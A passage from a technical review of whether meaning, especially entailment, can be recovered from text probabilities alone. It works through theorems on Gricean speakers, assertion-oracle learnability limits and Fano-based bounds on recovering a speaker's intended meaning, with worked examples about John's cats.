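$$p(xx) - p(xy) = \sum_{w \,:\, x \text{ true},\ y \text{ false}} \frac{p(w)}{n(w)^2}.$$

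Every term in this sum is positive, so the sum is zero only if it has no terms. In that case no world makes $x$ true and $y$ false, which is the definition of $x$ entailing $y$. The same argument works with END in place of the second $x$, so $p(xy) = p(x\,\text{END})$ also holds exactly when $x$ entails $y$.

Suppose John has 0, 1 or 2 cats, and speakers are equally likely to believe each of these. The language has two sentences, A ("John has at least one cat") and B ("John has at least two cats"). A speaker who believes John has no cats can only stop. A speaker who believes he has one cat can say A or stop, and a speaker who believes he has two can say A, say B or stop. Each belief contributes to the probability of each text as follows.

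| Text | 0 cats | 1 cat | 2 cats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0 | 0 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| B, then B | 0 | 0 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0 | 1/27 | 1/27 |
| A, then A | 0 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 13/108 |

B entails A because $p(BA) = p(BB)$, but A does not entail B because $p(AB)$ is 1/27 and $p(AA)$ is 13/108. After writing B, people are equally likely to write A, repeat B or stop, whereas after writing A they repeat it with probability 13/30 and write B with probability only 2/15.

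The whole gap between $p(AA)$ and $p(AB)$ comes from speakers who believe that John has exactly one cat. If only one speaker in a million believed that, the gap would shrink to one part in four million. If nobody believed it, which the assumption about the prior excludes, the equation would hold and A would seem to entail B. So the theorem recovers entailment relative to the worlds that someone in the population believes in. If every writer assumed that cats are mortal, "Tom is a cat" and "Tom will die one day" would pass the test just as "two cats" and "one cat" do.

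A little insincerity also breaks the exact equality. Suppose speakers who believe that John has one cat say B at 1% of their steps and split the rest evenly between A and END. Then $p(BA)$ is 0.0387 and $p(BB)$ is 0.0371, although B still entails A. The other comparison, 0.0387 against 0.1187, is still far from equal, so a test with some tolerance would give the right answers here. But the theorem provides no way to choose the tolerance.

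Real speakers try to tell people things, so they don't choose true sentences uniformly at random. They couldn't anyway, because a language has infinitely many sentences and no uniform distribution over them exists.

### Speakers who weigh information against cost

The philosopher H.P. Grice explained much of what people convey by maxims of conversation, such as giving enough information without saying too much. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) describes these maxims as grounded in rationality, and as allowing speakers to get their meaning across more economically than fully literal wording would. Researchers have built this idea into probabilistic models in which a speaker chooses words by considering their effect on a listener. The Gricean speaker of Merrill and colleagues belongs to this family. Having said $x$, it says $y$ with probability

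$$p(y \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)}{Z(x, w)}.$$

The term $I(y \mid x; w)$ is the information that $y$ adds for a listener who has already heard $x$, measured as the increase in the log probability that the listener gives to $w$. If $y$ raises the probability of $w$ from 1/4 to 1/2, the information is $\log 2$. If $y$ is false in $w$, the information is minus infinity and the speaker never says $y$. The cost $c(y)$ is higher for long or complicated sentences, $\alpha$ sets how much the speaker cares about being informative, and $Z(x,w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

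To find what entailment looks like in text from these speakers, put $g(x,w) = p(x \mid w)/Z(x,w)$ and average over worlds. Since $c(y)$ doesn't depend on the world, it comes out of the average:

$$p(xy) = e^{-c(y)}\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[g(x,w)\, e^{\alpha I(y \mid x; w)}\big].$$

END tells the listener nothing, so $p(x\,\text{END}) = e^{-c(\text{END})}\, \mathbb{E}_w[g(x,w)]$. Dividing gives

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{END})} = e^{c(\text{END}) - c(y)}\, R(x,y), \qquad R(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[g(x,w)\, e^{\alpha I(y \mid x; w)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_w[g(x,w)]}.$$

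$R(x,y)$ is a weighted average of $e^{\alpha I(y \mid x; w)}$ over the worlds in which $x$ is true, because $g$ is zero everywhere else.

Now suppose a speaker says $y$ twice. The repetition adds no information, so $R(y,y) = 1$, and the ratio $p(yy)/p(y\,\text{END})$ depends on nothing but the costs of $y$ and END. If $x$ entails $y$, a listener who has accepted $x$ learns nothing from $y$ either, so $R(x,y) = 1$ as well. Therefore, whenever $x$ entails $y$,

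$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{END})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{END})}.$$

The right-hand side cancels the part of $y$'s rarity that doesn't depend on the preceding text. A long sentence is rare after any text, and without the correction its rarity would look like a sign of redundancy or conflict.

In the cat example, suppose the listener has the same equal prior over the three worlds, $\alpha = 1$, and all costs are zero. For "B entails A", both sides of the equation equal 1. For "A entails B", the left side is 10/27 and the right side is 1, so the equation correctly fails.

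### Why the equation can hold without entailment

Merrill and colleagues originally stated, as Theorem 2, that the equation holds exactly when $x$ entails $y$. The derivation above shows that entailment implies the equation. The converse requires $R(x,y) = 1$ to imply that $y$ adds no information in any world where $x$ is true. But $R(x,y)$ is an average, which can equal 1 without every term being 1. The term is 0 in worlds where $y$ is false and greater than 1 in worlds where $y$ is true and informative, so together they can average to 1.

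Merrill and colleagues' correction gives the example of "I'm not in North America" and "I'm in a US state", which are both true only for someone in Hawaii. If people in Hawaii carried a fiftieth of the weight among those who say they are not in North America, and $e^{\alpha I}$ were 50 for them, the average would be exactly 1. The correction describes the problem as confusing entailment with near contradiction, and suggests that near contradictions may be rare in practice.

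The cats show that the sentences don't have to be anywhere near contradictory. Keep the three equally likely worlds, but let $\alpha = 2$ and give the sentences costs such that $e^{-c(A)} = 1/9$ and $e^{-c(B)} = 5/36$, with END free. The two costs are then about 2.2 and 2.0, so nothing about them is extreme. Working through the definitions:

- A speaker who believes in one cat opens with A with probability 1/5 and then stops with probability 9/10.
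- A speaker who believes in two cats opens with A with probability 1/10, and then says B with probability 1/3 or stops with probability 3/5.

$p(AB) = 1/90$ and $p(A\,\text{END}) = 2/25$, so their ratio is 5/36. The ratio $p(BB)/p(B\,\text{END})$ is also 5/36. The equation therefore holds for "B entails A", which is true, and also for "A entails B", which is false. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that "at least one cat" and "at least two cats" are synonyms. Exact equality requires particular costs, but with a slightly different cost for B the two sides would still be nearly equal, which is just as bad for anyone working with estimates.

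So if the equation fails, $x$ does not entail $y$. If it holds, $x$ may or may not entail $y$.

Merrill and colleagues left open whether some other test that uses only text could do better. For their idealised speakers one can, and it takes only the definitions to see why. A Gricean speaker never says anything false in $w$ and gives every true sentence some positive probability. So $p(xz) = 0$ exactly when no world makes both $x$ and $z$ true. Suppose also that for each sentence that could be false, the language has another sentence that is true exactly when the first is false. Then:

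$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \text{for every sentence } z, \text{ if } p(yz) = 0 \text{ then } p(xz) = 0.$$

If $x$ entails $y$, anything that conflicts with $y$ also conflicts with $x$. If $x$ does not entail $y$, the negation of $y$ never follows $y$ but sometimes follows $x$. In the example, the negation of B is C, "John has at most one cat". Nobody who has said B goes on to say C, but some people who have said A do, so A does not entail B. Someone using the table doesn't need to know which sentence is the negation of which, because the test checks every sentence.

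Entailment is therefore identifiable from the text of perfectly Gricean speakers whose language has negation. The test is unworkable in practice because it depends on distinguishing a probability of zero from a very small one. People sometimes contradict themselves, and softmax never produces a zero. A graded version is more promising. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (2023) represents a sentence by the probabilities of its possible continuations, and reports that the result largely agrees with human judgments of entailment.

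### Repetition and cost

The derivation depends most on the assumption that known information never helps the listener. This assumption sets $R$ to 1 both when $y$ follows $x$ and when $y$ follows itself. But real listeners mishear, skim and forget, so speakers have good reason to repeat important information.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, estimated how far people depart from the Gricean speaker model. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, and counted how often the first five already entailed the sixth, using two automatic classifiers and then removing errors by hand. One restaurant reviewer, for example, complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then added that it was not an orange but a lemon. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia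 to 1.88% in one of the news collections. If a Gricean speaker could always replace an entailed sentence with an equally long one that conveys 10 nats of information (the unit based on natural logarithms), the entailed sentence would have a probability of at most $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Under that assumption, even Wikipedia's writers are redundant about fifty times more often than the model allows.

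Some of this redundancy is easy to accommodate. If the listener misses each sentence with some fixed probability, the original equation breaks down, but Merrill, Wu and colleagues proved that a speaker model of this kind has its own version of the test. It repeats the opening sentence $n$ times, comparing $p(x^n y)/p(x^n\,\text{END})$ with $p(y^{n+1})/p(y^n\,\text{END})$. By then the listener has almost certainly caught $x$, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with $n$. (The coincidences that break the converse remain.)

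People also state conclusions after giving the reasons for them, and mishearing does not explain that. The original model assumes that a sentence costs the same wherever it appears, whereas a good explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the amount by which $x$ lowers the cost of $y$. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation and subtracting gives a score that was $\log R(x,y)$ in the original model and now becomes

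$$\log R(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y).$$

If sentences often help to explain what they entail, the savings could outweigh $\log R$ and make entailed sentences more likely to follow. Merrill, Wu and colleagues suggest this may be why the test mostly worked better on real language models with its sign reversed.

Costs also have to be the same for everyone, because the derivation takes $e^{-c(y)}$ out of the average over speakers. If a sentence has a lower cost for lawyers than for children, the people who write $x$ may differ from the people who write $y$, and the ratio for $yy$ would then measure the cost of $y$ for the wrong group. Finally, the derivation assumes Gricean speakers, who want to inform the listener about the world in general, but real speakers are usually answering a particular question.

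### A general theorem that gives no method

Merrill and colleagues also proved Theorem 6, which does not depend on a particular model of the speaker. A semantics $\mu$ assigns truth conditions to every sentence, and $p_\mu$ is the distribution of texts that speakers produce when their language has that semantics. An entailment isomorphism that works for every $\mu$ exists if and only if every two semantics that differ on some entailment lead to different probabilities for at least one text.

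For the proof, suppose two semantics yield the same distribution but disagree about whether $x$ entails $y$. Any relation defined by probabilities is the same for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Conversely, suppose semantics that yield the same distribution always agree about entailment. Then we can determine the entailments from a distribution by finding any semantics that would have produced it and checking which entailments hold in it.

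Finding a semantics that would have produced the text distribution means searching every possible assignment of truth conditions to every sentence and, for each one, working out what speakers would write. This description is not an algorithm, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be computable efficiently, or at all. The search also requires knowing the function from $\mu$ to $p_\mu$, which is a complete theory of how people turn meanings into text.

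By Theorem 6, text fixes entailment exactly when every difference in entailment, however remote, changes the probability of some text. Merrill and colleagues conclude that an ideal language model fully encodes every semantic relation, on the grounds that semantics uncontroversially influences what people say. But semantics could influence speech without meeting the theorem's condition. Lewis describes a variant of English that differs from ours only in sentences of more than 100,000 words. Its semantics influences speech as much as that of English does. Yet if readers of both languages would give up on such sentences in the same way, the texts would be identical, while the long sentences would entail different things. Whether human language meets the condition is still open.

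### Relabelled worlds and consistent liars

Even when text fixes entailment, it leaves something out. The next two arguments are elementary and use only the definitions of worlds and speakers.

Suppose we swap the world with no cats and the world with two in the first cat example, where speakers are uniformly truthful. A now means "John has at most one cat", and B means "John has no cats". Speakers who believe that John has no cats now have three options, those who believe he has one still have two, and those who believe he has two can only stop. Because the three beliefs are equally common, every text keeps its probability, so $p(BA)$ is still 1/27 and $p(AA)$ is still 13/108. B still entails A, since having no cats means having at most one.

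The same argument works in general. Suppose we rename the worlds in any way, and each renamed world keeps its prior and its speakers' habits. Every sum over worlds then contains the same terms in a different order, so no probability changes, and any set of worlds that contained another still does. The new worlds could be possible numbers of bicycles in a shed, with no connection to cats. At best, then, text probabilities fix truth conditions up to a renaming of worlds, which preserves entailment but not subject matter. This goes further than the permutation argument about reference, which left every sentence's truth conditions unchanged.

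Knowledge of what people believe, which a table of text probabilities does not include, could narrow the choice. The probability $p(BB)$ equals one ninth of the share of speakers who believe B is true. If that share were small, and someone knew from other sources that very few people believe John has two cats while most believe he has none, they could prefer "at least two cats" to "no cats" as the meaning of B.

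In the other argument, the worlds stay the same but every meaning is reversed, so each sentence is true exactly where it used to be false. A now means "John has no cats" and B means "John has at most one cat". Speakers now always lie, choosing at random among the false sentences and END. Someone who believes that John has two cats can say A or B, since both are false. Someone who believes he has one can say only A, and someone who believes he has none can say neither. The truthful speakers had these same options, so the liars produce the same texts with the same probabilities. But in the liars' language A entails B and not the other way round, because reversing the meanings turns $[\![x]\!] \subseteq [\![y]\!]$ into $[\![y]\!] \subseteq [\![x]\!]$.

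Applying Theorem 1 to the liars' language would therefore reverse every one-way entailment. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only truthful speakers, but it shows how much the result depends on that assumption. An investigator couldn't determine from the texts which population had written them.

Lewis's account of convention helps explain why a community of consistent liars sounds absurd. If everyone who says A believes that John has a cat, listeners will soon take A as a sign that he has one. The speakers are then truthful, and their listeners trusting, in the original language, so there is no longer any reason to describe them as lying in a reversed one. This seems a good reply for ordinary English, but it relies on what listeners come to believe, which a distribution over texts doesn't record.

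### How much text the test would need

All of this assumes exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues also asked how large a corpus someone would need in order to estimate them by counting. To judge a text's probability to within a given percentage, one has to see it many times, so the corpus has to grow in proportion to $1/p(z)$. With $n$ sampled texts, the error in $\log p(z)$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta\, n\, p(z)}}$$

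except with a probability of about $\delta$, plus the chance that $z$ never appears at all.

For Gricean speakers $1/p(z)$ grows exponentially with the cost of $z$. Merrill and colleagues made this concrete by supposing that each extra word makes a sentence 21 times less probable, a figure they based on GPT-3's predictions, and that $x$ and $y$ are both true half the time. They allowed an error of 1 in the test's log score and a 10% chance of failure. For sentences of $\ell$ words, their formula gives

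$$n \approx 1280 \times 21^{\ell + 1},$$

which is about $5 \times 10^9$ for four-word sentences and $4 \times 10^{17}$ for ten-word ones. These figures lie behind the earlier estimates of roughly $10^{10}$ and $10^{17}$ sentences. The second is some ten million times the size of GPT-3's training data.

The calculation seems to drop a factor of two in the exponent. The test requires probabilities for two-sentence texts, so Merrill and colleagues set the cost of a pair at $2(\ell+1)\log 21$, but the exponent in their final formula is $\ell+1$ instead of $2(\ell+1)$. With the factor restored, four-word sentences require about $2 \times 10^{16}$ samples and ten-word sentences about $10^{32}$. Both the original and corrected sample sizes are meant to guarantee the accuracy, and somewhat smaller ones might be enough. But an error of 1 is large. In the Gricean cat example, the log score for "A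 entails B" is $\log(10/27)$, or about $-0.99$, and an error of that size could make it look like zero, the score for entailment.

A language model can assign a probability to a text it has never seen, so it might make up for the missing data. In the 2022 simulations, a simple model that predicted each word of an invented language from the previous two did better than counting. But a low training loss does not guarantee that a model has the right probabilities for this test. Training minimises the KL divergence from the corpus, which weights each text by how often it occurs, and the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, which is tiny for most sentences.

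Suppose the true value of $p(yy)$ is $10^{-12}$ and the model gives it $10^{-9}$, taking the extra probability evenly from all other texts. The KL divergence rises by about a billionth of a nat, too little to notice in a training curve, but the test's log score shifts by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. An error in this direction is quite plausible because transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, tend to copy from earlier in the text. Merrill, Wu and colleagues suspect that transformers overestimate $p(yy)$ for this reason. Someone who knew the cost $c(y)$ of every sentence $y$ could drop $p(yy)$ and compare $p(x\,\text{END})/p(xy)$ directly with $e^{c(y) - c(\text{END})}$, but nobody has a list of those costs.

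## Proofs of what text cannot determine

The proofs about truthful speakers assume that the exact probability of every text is known and that a sentence's truth conditions are the same wherever it appears. Real learners have a finite amount of text, and the word "it" can refer to something different in every sentence. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved that such a learner can face an impossible task, even with far better evidence than a corpus provides. Cheng and Cotterell proved a limit on how often anyone can work out what a speaker meant from the words alone.

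### Assertions as evidence

Critics of Bender and Koller pointed to unit tests, which contain assertions. A programmer might write `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3`, which stops the program with an error unless both sides have the same value. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, so a large body of code contains many true statements about the values of expressions. English has rough counterparts, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

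Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues gave their learner something much better than a body of code. Write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ for the value of the expression $e$ in the language $L$ when it stands in the context $\kappa$, which here means the text before and after it. Their assertion oracle takes any two expressions and any context, and returns

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

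The oracle is never wrong, and the learner may ask about programs that nobody would bother to write.

The learner's task, semantic emulation, involves two programs. The first takes an expression, queries the oracle a finite number of times and outputs a representation of the expression. The second takes two representations and a context, and must determine without the oracle whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages is emulatable if a single pair of programs does this correctly for every language in the class, in every context.

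As with entailment, this requires no knowledge of reference. A learner could match "2+2" with "4" without any idea that these are numbers.

### Transparent languages

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Sums of whole numbers are strongly transparent, since "2+6" equals 8 both on its own and in "2+6+4". Python is not, because `x + 6` evaluates to 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`.

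Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that the strongly transparent languages are emulatable. To represent an expression, the first program goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. It checks whether each string has the same value as the expression when both stand alone, stops at the first match, and records that string's position in the list. For both "2+2" and "1+3", it stops at "4" and records the same position. The search always ends, because the expression itself is on the list.

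The second program only has to compare positions. If the positions match, the two expressions have the same value on their own, so in a transparent language they have the same value in every context.

A similar method works for entailment, given an oracle that answers questions about it. The first program records how the expression relates to every string in the list up to and including itself. For any two expressions, the later one's record therefore contains the answer. The size of these records and the number of questions in both methods grow exponentially with the length of the expression, so the proof shows only that emulation is possible in principle.

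### A language with a hidden number

For the negative result, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues built a family of languages out of two short Python programs. One of them is:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here `n` stands for a numeral that the programmer writes out, such as 7 or 5000, and `M` is a constant of the language. Its value $m$ is a whole number or infinity and never appears in the text. The other program is the same except that its last line is `print(True)`. Each value of $m$ gives a different language $L_m$. In each language, `leq()` is `True` when $n$ is less than $m$ and `False` otherwise, so its value depends on the context, which includes $n$.

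Suppose some pair of programs could emulate every language in this family. When run on $L_\infty$, where `leq()` is always true, the first program must build its representations of `leq()` and `True` after finitely many queries. Suppose the largest number in those queries is one million.

When the first program runs on the language in which $m$ is 1,000,001, its first query returns the same answer as before, so it makes the same second query, and so on to the end. It therefore produces the same representations. But when $n$ is 1,000,001, `leq()` is true in $L_\infty$ and false in the other language. The second program receives identical inputs in the two cases and must return the same output, so it is wrong in one of them. If the first program had queried larger numbers, the same argument would have worked with a larger $m$.

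Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues describe emulation here as uncomputable, but the programs are trivial to run for anyone who knows $m$. The proof would hold even if the second program could compute anything, because no finite number of answers determines $m$. The complete, infinite list of answers would determine it, since $m$ is the smallest $n$ for which `leq()` and `True` differ, or infinity if they never do. So the assertions determine the semantics, but no learner can extract it. Cheng and Cotterell describe the 2021 result as holding even for a learner with unlimited data, which is right only if "unlimited" means any finite amount.

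This proof is close to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, where a finite record of sums can't rule out a change of rule just beyond it. The proof has two weaknesses as a guide to real learners. It needs numerals of unlimited size, and it counts a single mistake in a single context as failure. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues note that if $n$ has a maximum, the learner can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. With a maximum of one million, twenty questions are enough. They left open what would happen under a probabilistic standard that tolerated some errors.

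Context-dependence alone does not make emulation impossible. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* that a learner can master any finite language, transparent or opaque, by listing every case. The hidden number makes emulation impossible because it affects infinitely many contexts, and nothing in the first million reveals what happens in the rest. English words such as "it" and "here" probably don't work this way. People seem to work out what they stand for from fairly few cues, although some of those cues are not in the text. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues expect natural language to be at least as hard as their example, but their proof does not cover it.

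### Authors who disagree

In an appendix, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues consider a corpus by many authors with different beliefs. They count a sentence as true if at least one author believes it, and their oracle returns 1 for a pair of sentences if at least one author gives both the same truth value. Even a complete list of the oracle's answers can then fail to determine what the sentences mean.

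Suppose two authors each deny that John has a cat and that he has a dog. In a second scenario, the first author still denies both, but the second denies that John has a cat and believes that he has a dog. The oracle returns 1 in both scenarios because the first author treats "John has a cat" and "John has a dog" alike. But the two sentences have the same status only in the first scenario, where nobody believes either.

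This is a real failure of determination, but it arises because the oracle discards frequencies. All the authors treat the sentences alike in the first scenario, and only half do in the second. Text probabilities could reflect that difference, and the theorem about truthful speakers depends on such differences.

### Recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell ask about a speaker's intended meaning, $M$, which is what the speaker wants to get across on one occasion. The utterance $U$ is the words, and the context $C$ is everything else the speaker and listener share, including their surroundings, who they are and what they said earlier. In Cheng and Cotterell's example, two people have just had dinner and one asks, in Mandarin, whether the other has chewing gum, leaving out "you" as Mandarin allows. The listener understands, but someone who saw only the words might wonder whether the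 question was about "you", "he" or "they".

They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Four equally likely options amount to two bits of uncertainty, and eight to three. $H(M \mid U)$ is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once one knows the utterance, and $H(M \mid U, C)$ is what remains once one knows the context as well. The difference between them is the information that the context adds, written $I(M; C \mid U)$. Rearranging that definition gives

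$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who was there, which Cheng and Cotterell take to be small because people usually understand each other. The second term is what someone who has only the words is missing.

Next, let $Z$ be any representation computed from the utterance, such as a model's hidden state. Computation can't add information about the meaning that the utterance didn't contain, so $H(M \mid Z) \ge H(M \mid U)$. Suppose someone guesses the meaning from $Z$ and is right with probability $p$. To tell this person the true meaning, one could first say whether the guess was right. That takes at most

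$$H_2(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, one also has to say which of the other $|\mathcal{M}| - 1$ meanings is correct, and this takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$ bits. Together these must cover the remaining uncertainty:

$$H(M \mid U) \;\le\; H_2(p) + (1-p)\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1).$$

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the left side is large, $p$ cannot be close to 1.

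Suppose there are ten possible meanings and two bits of uncertainty remain. With $p = 0.70$, the right side is $0.88 + 0.30 \times 3.17$, or about 1.83, which is less than the required 2. With $p = 0.66$, it is $0.92 + 0.34 \times 3.17$, or about 2.00. So no method of guessing can be right more than about 66% of the time.

With two bits of uncertainty about which of ten meanings an utterance has, a guesser can be right 66% of the time if every utterance makes one meaning 66% likely and the other nine equally likely. If every utterance instead leaves four equally likely meanings, the uncertainty is still two bits, but the best guess is right only 25% of the time.

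The derivation does not involve training. The ceiling holds even if the guesser knows precisely how speakers pair words with meanings, and it applies equally to a native speaker of Mandarin who reads one subtitle with the picture covered. It is therefore a limit on what a single utterance contains, although the paper's title, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, describes a limit on learning. Conversely, a ceiling of 100% would not show that text is enough to learn from. If every utterance had exactly one meaning, $H(M \mid U)$ would be zero, but a learner with only text could still confuse numbers of cats with numbers of bicycles.

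### Tests on invented languages and Mandarin subtitles

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the bound on six invented languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances each name one meaning. The other five reveal nothing on their own, but identify a meaning when combined with the context. The languages differ in how often speakers use the ten that name a meaning. Cheng and Cotterell then trained a small neural network to guess meanings from utterances. Its accuracy rose as the utterances became more informative and stayed within the bound.

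The bound had to hold, because the exact probabilities were known and the inequality is a theorem. The gap between the bound and the best achievable accuracy is more informative. When speakers use the plain utterances 40% of the time, about two bits of uncertainty remain, so the upper bound on accuracy is again 0.66. But the best achievable accuracy is only 0.46, which comes from getting those 40% right and guessing the rest with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

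The Mandarin data, more than two million television subtitles with English translations, came from *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2018). Cheng and Cotterell kept the 904,996 subtitles with exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. Speakers had dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of these. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant, and the estimated ceiling was about 0.93. A simple baseline, which copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", scored 0.85. Cheng and Cotterell then trained probes on the hidden states of six open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion weights, three of which also process images. None did much better than the baseline.

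Cheng and Cotterell suggest that these utterances contain little information about the missing pronoun, but the evidence for this is not strong. They computed the ceiling from only thirteen forms (the twelve pronouns and no pronoun), whereas the models read whole sentences. The rest of a sentence can help identify the pronoun. For example, a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than about "I". The ceiling for whole sentences could therefore be higher than 0.93.

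The "true" pronouns are also uncertain, because software inferred them by aligning the subtitles with their English translations, and no speaker confirmed them. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, of 93% for this software. A second program, which labelled the Chinese without using the English, scored 65%. The baseline's 0.85 implies that it gets only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns right. An F1 score of 65% and an accuracy of about 25% are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that Chinese text contains more information about dropped pronouns than the probes found.

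### Colour naming, and a gap in the proof

For meanings that vary continuously, Cheng and Cotterell used a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same three patches of colour. The speaker knows which one is the target and describes it in a chat box, and the listener clicks on a patch. Listeners were right 97% of the time when the colours were very different and 83% when all three were similar. Speakers adapted their descriptions to the other patches, sometimes using different basic colour words for the same target.

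Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 successful rounds and trained probes to predict the target colour from the speaker's message alone. Each colour was a point in a three-dimensional space with axes from 0 to 1, and a prediction was correct if it fell within $\epsilon$ of the target. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the estimated ceiling was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it. The same held for every other tolerance they tried, from 0.01 to 0.75.

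Fano's inequality requires a finite list of meanings, so the proof uses as many reference points as fit at least $2\epsilon$ apart and replaces each colour with the nearest one. It then assumes that any guess within $\epsilon$ of the true colour has the same nearest reference point as that colour. This is false for colours whose two nearest reference points are almost equally close.

The formula can give a ceiling that is too low. Suppose the reference points are the four corners of a square with sides of length 2, and the tolerance is 1. Suppose also that every meaning lies within a tenth of the centre, equally often towards each corner, and that the utterance gives no information about the meaning. Someone who guesses the centre will always be within the tolerance. But the uncertainty about which corner is nearest is two bits, so the formula gives a ceiling of 25%.

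A correct version of the inequality would have to allow for uncertainty about the region even after a good guess. If up to $k$ regions lie within $\epsilon$ of a guess, this uncertainty adds as much as $p \log_2 k$ bits to the right side and raises the ceiling. Cheng and Cotterell also tested eight invented languages with continuous meanings. These largely avoid the problem because their meanings cluster more tightly than real colours do, with each one within 0.1 of a reference point.

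The 0.70 ceiling is therefore an estimate, not a proven limit. It also depends on a classifier, built on language models' features, that measures the remaining uncertainty, and a poor classifier would make the ceiling too low. These problems don't affect the ordinary observation that "blue" doesn't identify a shade, or the bound for finite lists of meanings.

### When the context is itself text

The context in these bounds includes the earlier conversation. A model that reads a whole transcript has that part of the context, whereas the probes saw each subtitle or message by itself. Split the context into the earlier text, $T$, and everything else, $E$. The same identity then gives

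$$H(M \mid U, T) = H(M \mid U, T, E) + I(M; E \mid U, T).$$

The left side can't be larger than $H(M \mid U)$, and may be far smaller. For example, if the previous subtitle was "You always carry gum", the missing pronoun is fairly easy to guess. For a model reading a long text, the ceiling depends on what the surroundings would add to everything written so far. People talking over dinner can leave a lot unsaid because they share the same surroundings. Someone writing for strangers has good reason to put what the reader needs on the page, so the ceiling is probably much higher for encyclopedias and novels than for isolated subtitles. Cheng and Cotterell did not measure this but suggest it for future work.

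### Why the positive theorems still hold

In Merrill and colleagues' theorem about uniformly truthful speakers, sentences have fixed truth conditions, so the language is transparent in the relevant sense. The investigator can also consult the table of probabilities after hearing the question. In the hidden-number languages, if programmers write only true assertions, an investigator with their table could look up the program with $n = 1{,}000{,}001$ and see whether anyone ever asserts `leq()` there. The learner in the 2021 proof, however, must finish asking its questions before it is given the context that matters. A trained language model is in a similar position, since its weights are finite and training fixes them before anyone writes the prompt.

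The bound on intended meaning is compatible with the theorem for a different reason, which the first example of John's cats illustrates. A speaker who believes John has one cat opens with "John has at least one cat" half the time, and a speaker who believes he has two does so a third of the time. The two beliefs are equally common, so a listener who hears that sentence should guess that the speaker believes John has one cat, and will be right three times in five. Even with a perfect table of text probabilities, the listener can't do better. But the same table is enough to work out that "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat", because entailment depends on which beliefs are compatible with each sentence across the whole population, not on which one this speaker holds.

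## Experiments with invented languages and ordinary text

Researchers who invent a language decide which of its sentences are true in which worlds, so they can check whether a model has recovered the semantics from text. They can also make the speakers behave exactly as a theory assumes. With English, people have to judge which sentences entail which others, and nobody knows exactly how speakers choose their sentences.

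### Simulated Gricean speakers

Merrill and colleagues tested their entailment equation on a language with three worlds and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of worlds. Each utterance is represented by three digits, so 110 is true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3. The utterance 111 is true everywhere and ends the text. Simulated Gricean speakers, a third of them in each world, produced corpora ranging from 2 texts to 10 million. The researchers estimated text probabilities from each corpus by counting and with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it.

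They then took the logarithm of each side of the equation and subtracted:

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{END})} - \log \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{END})}$$

In theory this score is zero whenever $x$ entails $y$. Across about 1.1 million pairs of texts, each up to six utterances long, the average score was much closer to zero for entailed pairs than for the others. Longer texts needed larger corpora. The trigram model separated the two groups better than counting did and was less sensitive to length.

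The task was easy for a trigram model because any two different utterances that are compatible and nontrivial leave only one possible world. After 110 and 011, for example, the speaker must be in world 2. The last two utterances therefore usually contain everything relevant, which is rarely true of the last two words in English.

The result also depends on $\alpha$, which sets how much speakers care about being informative. Suppose a speaker says 110 and then 010. The second utterance rules out one of two equally likely worlds, so it conveys $\log 2$ of information, and only half of those who said 110 could truthfully say it. The average $R$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^{\alpha}$. More generally, if a listener who has heard $x$ gives $y$ a probability of $q$, and the speakers who say $x$ are in line with that expectation, then

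$$\hat{E}(x,y) = (\alpha - 1)\log(1/q).$$

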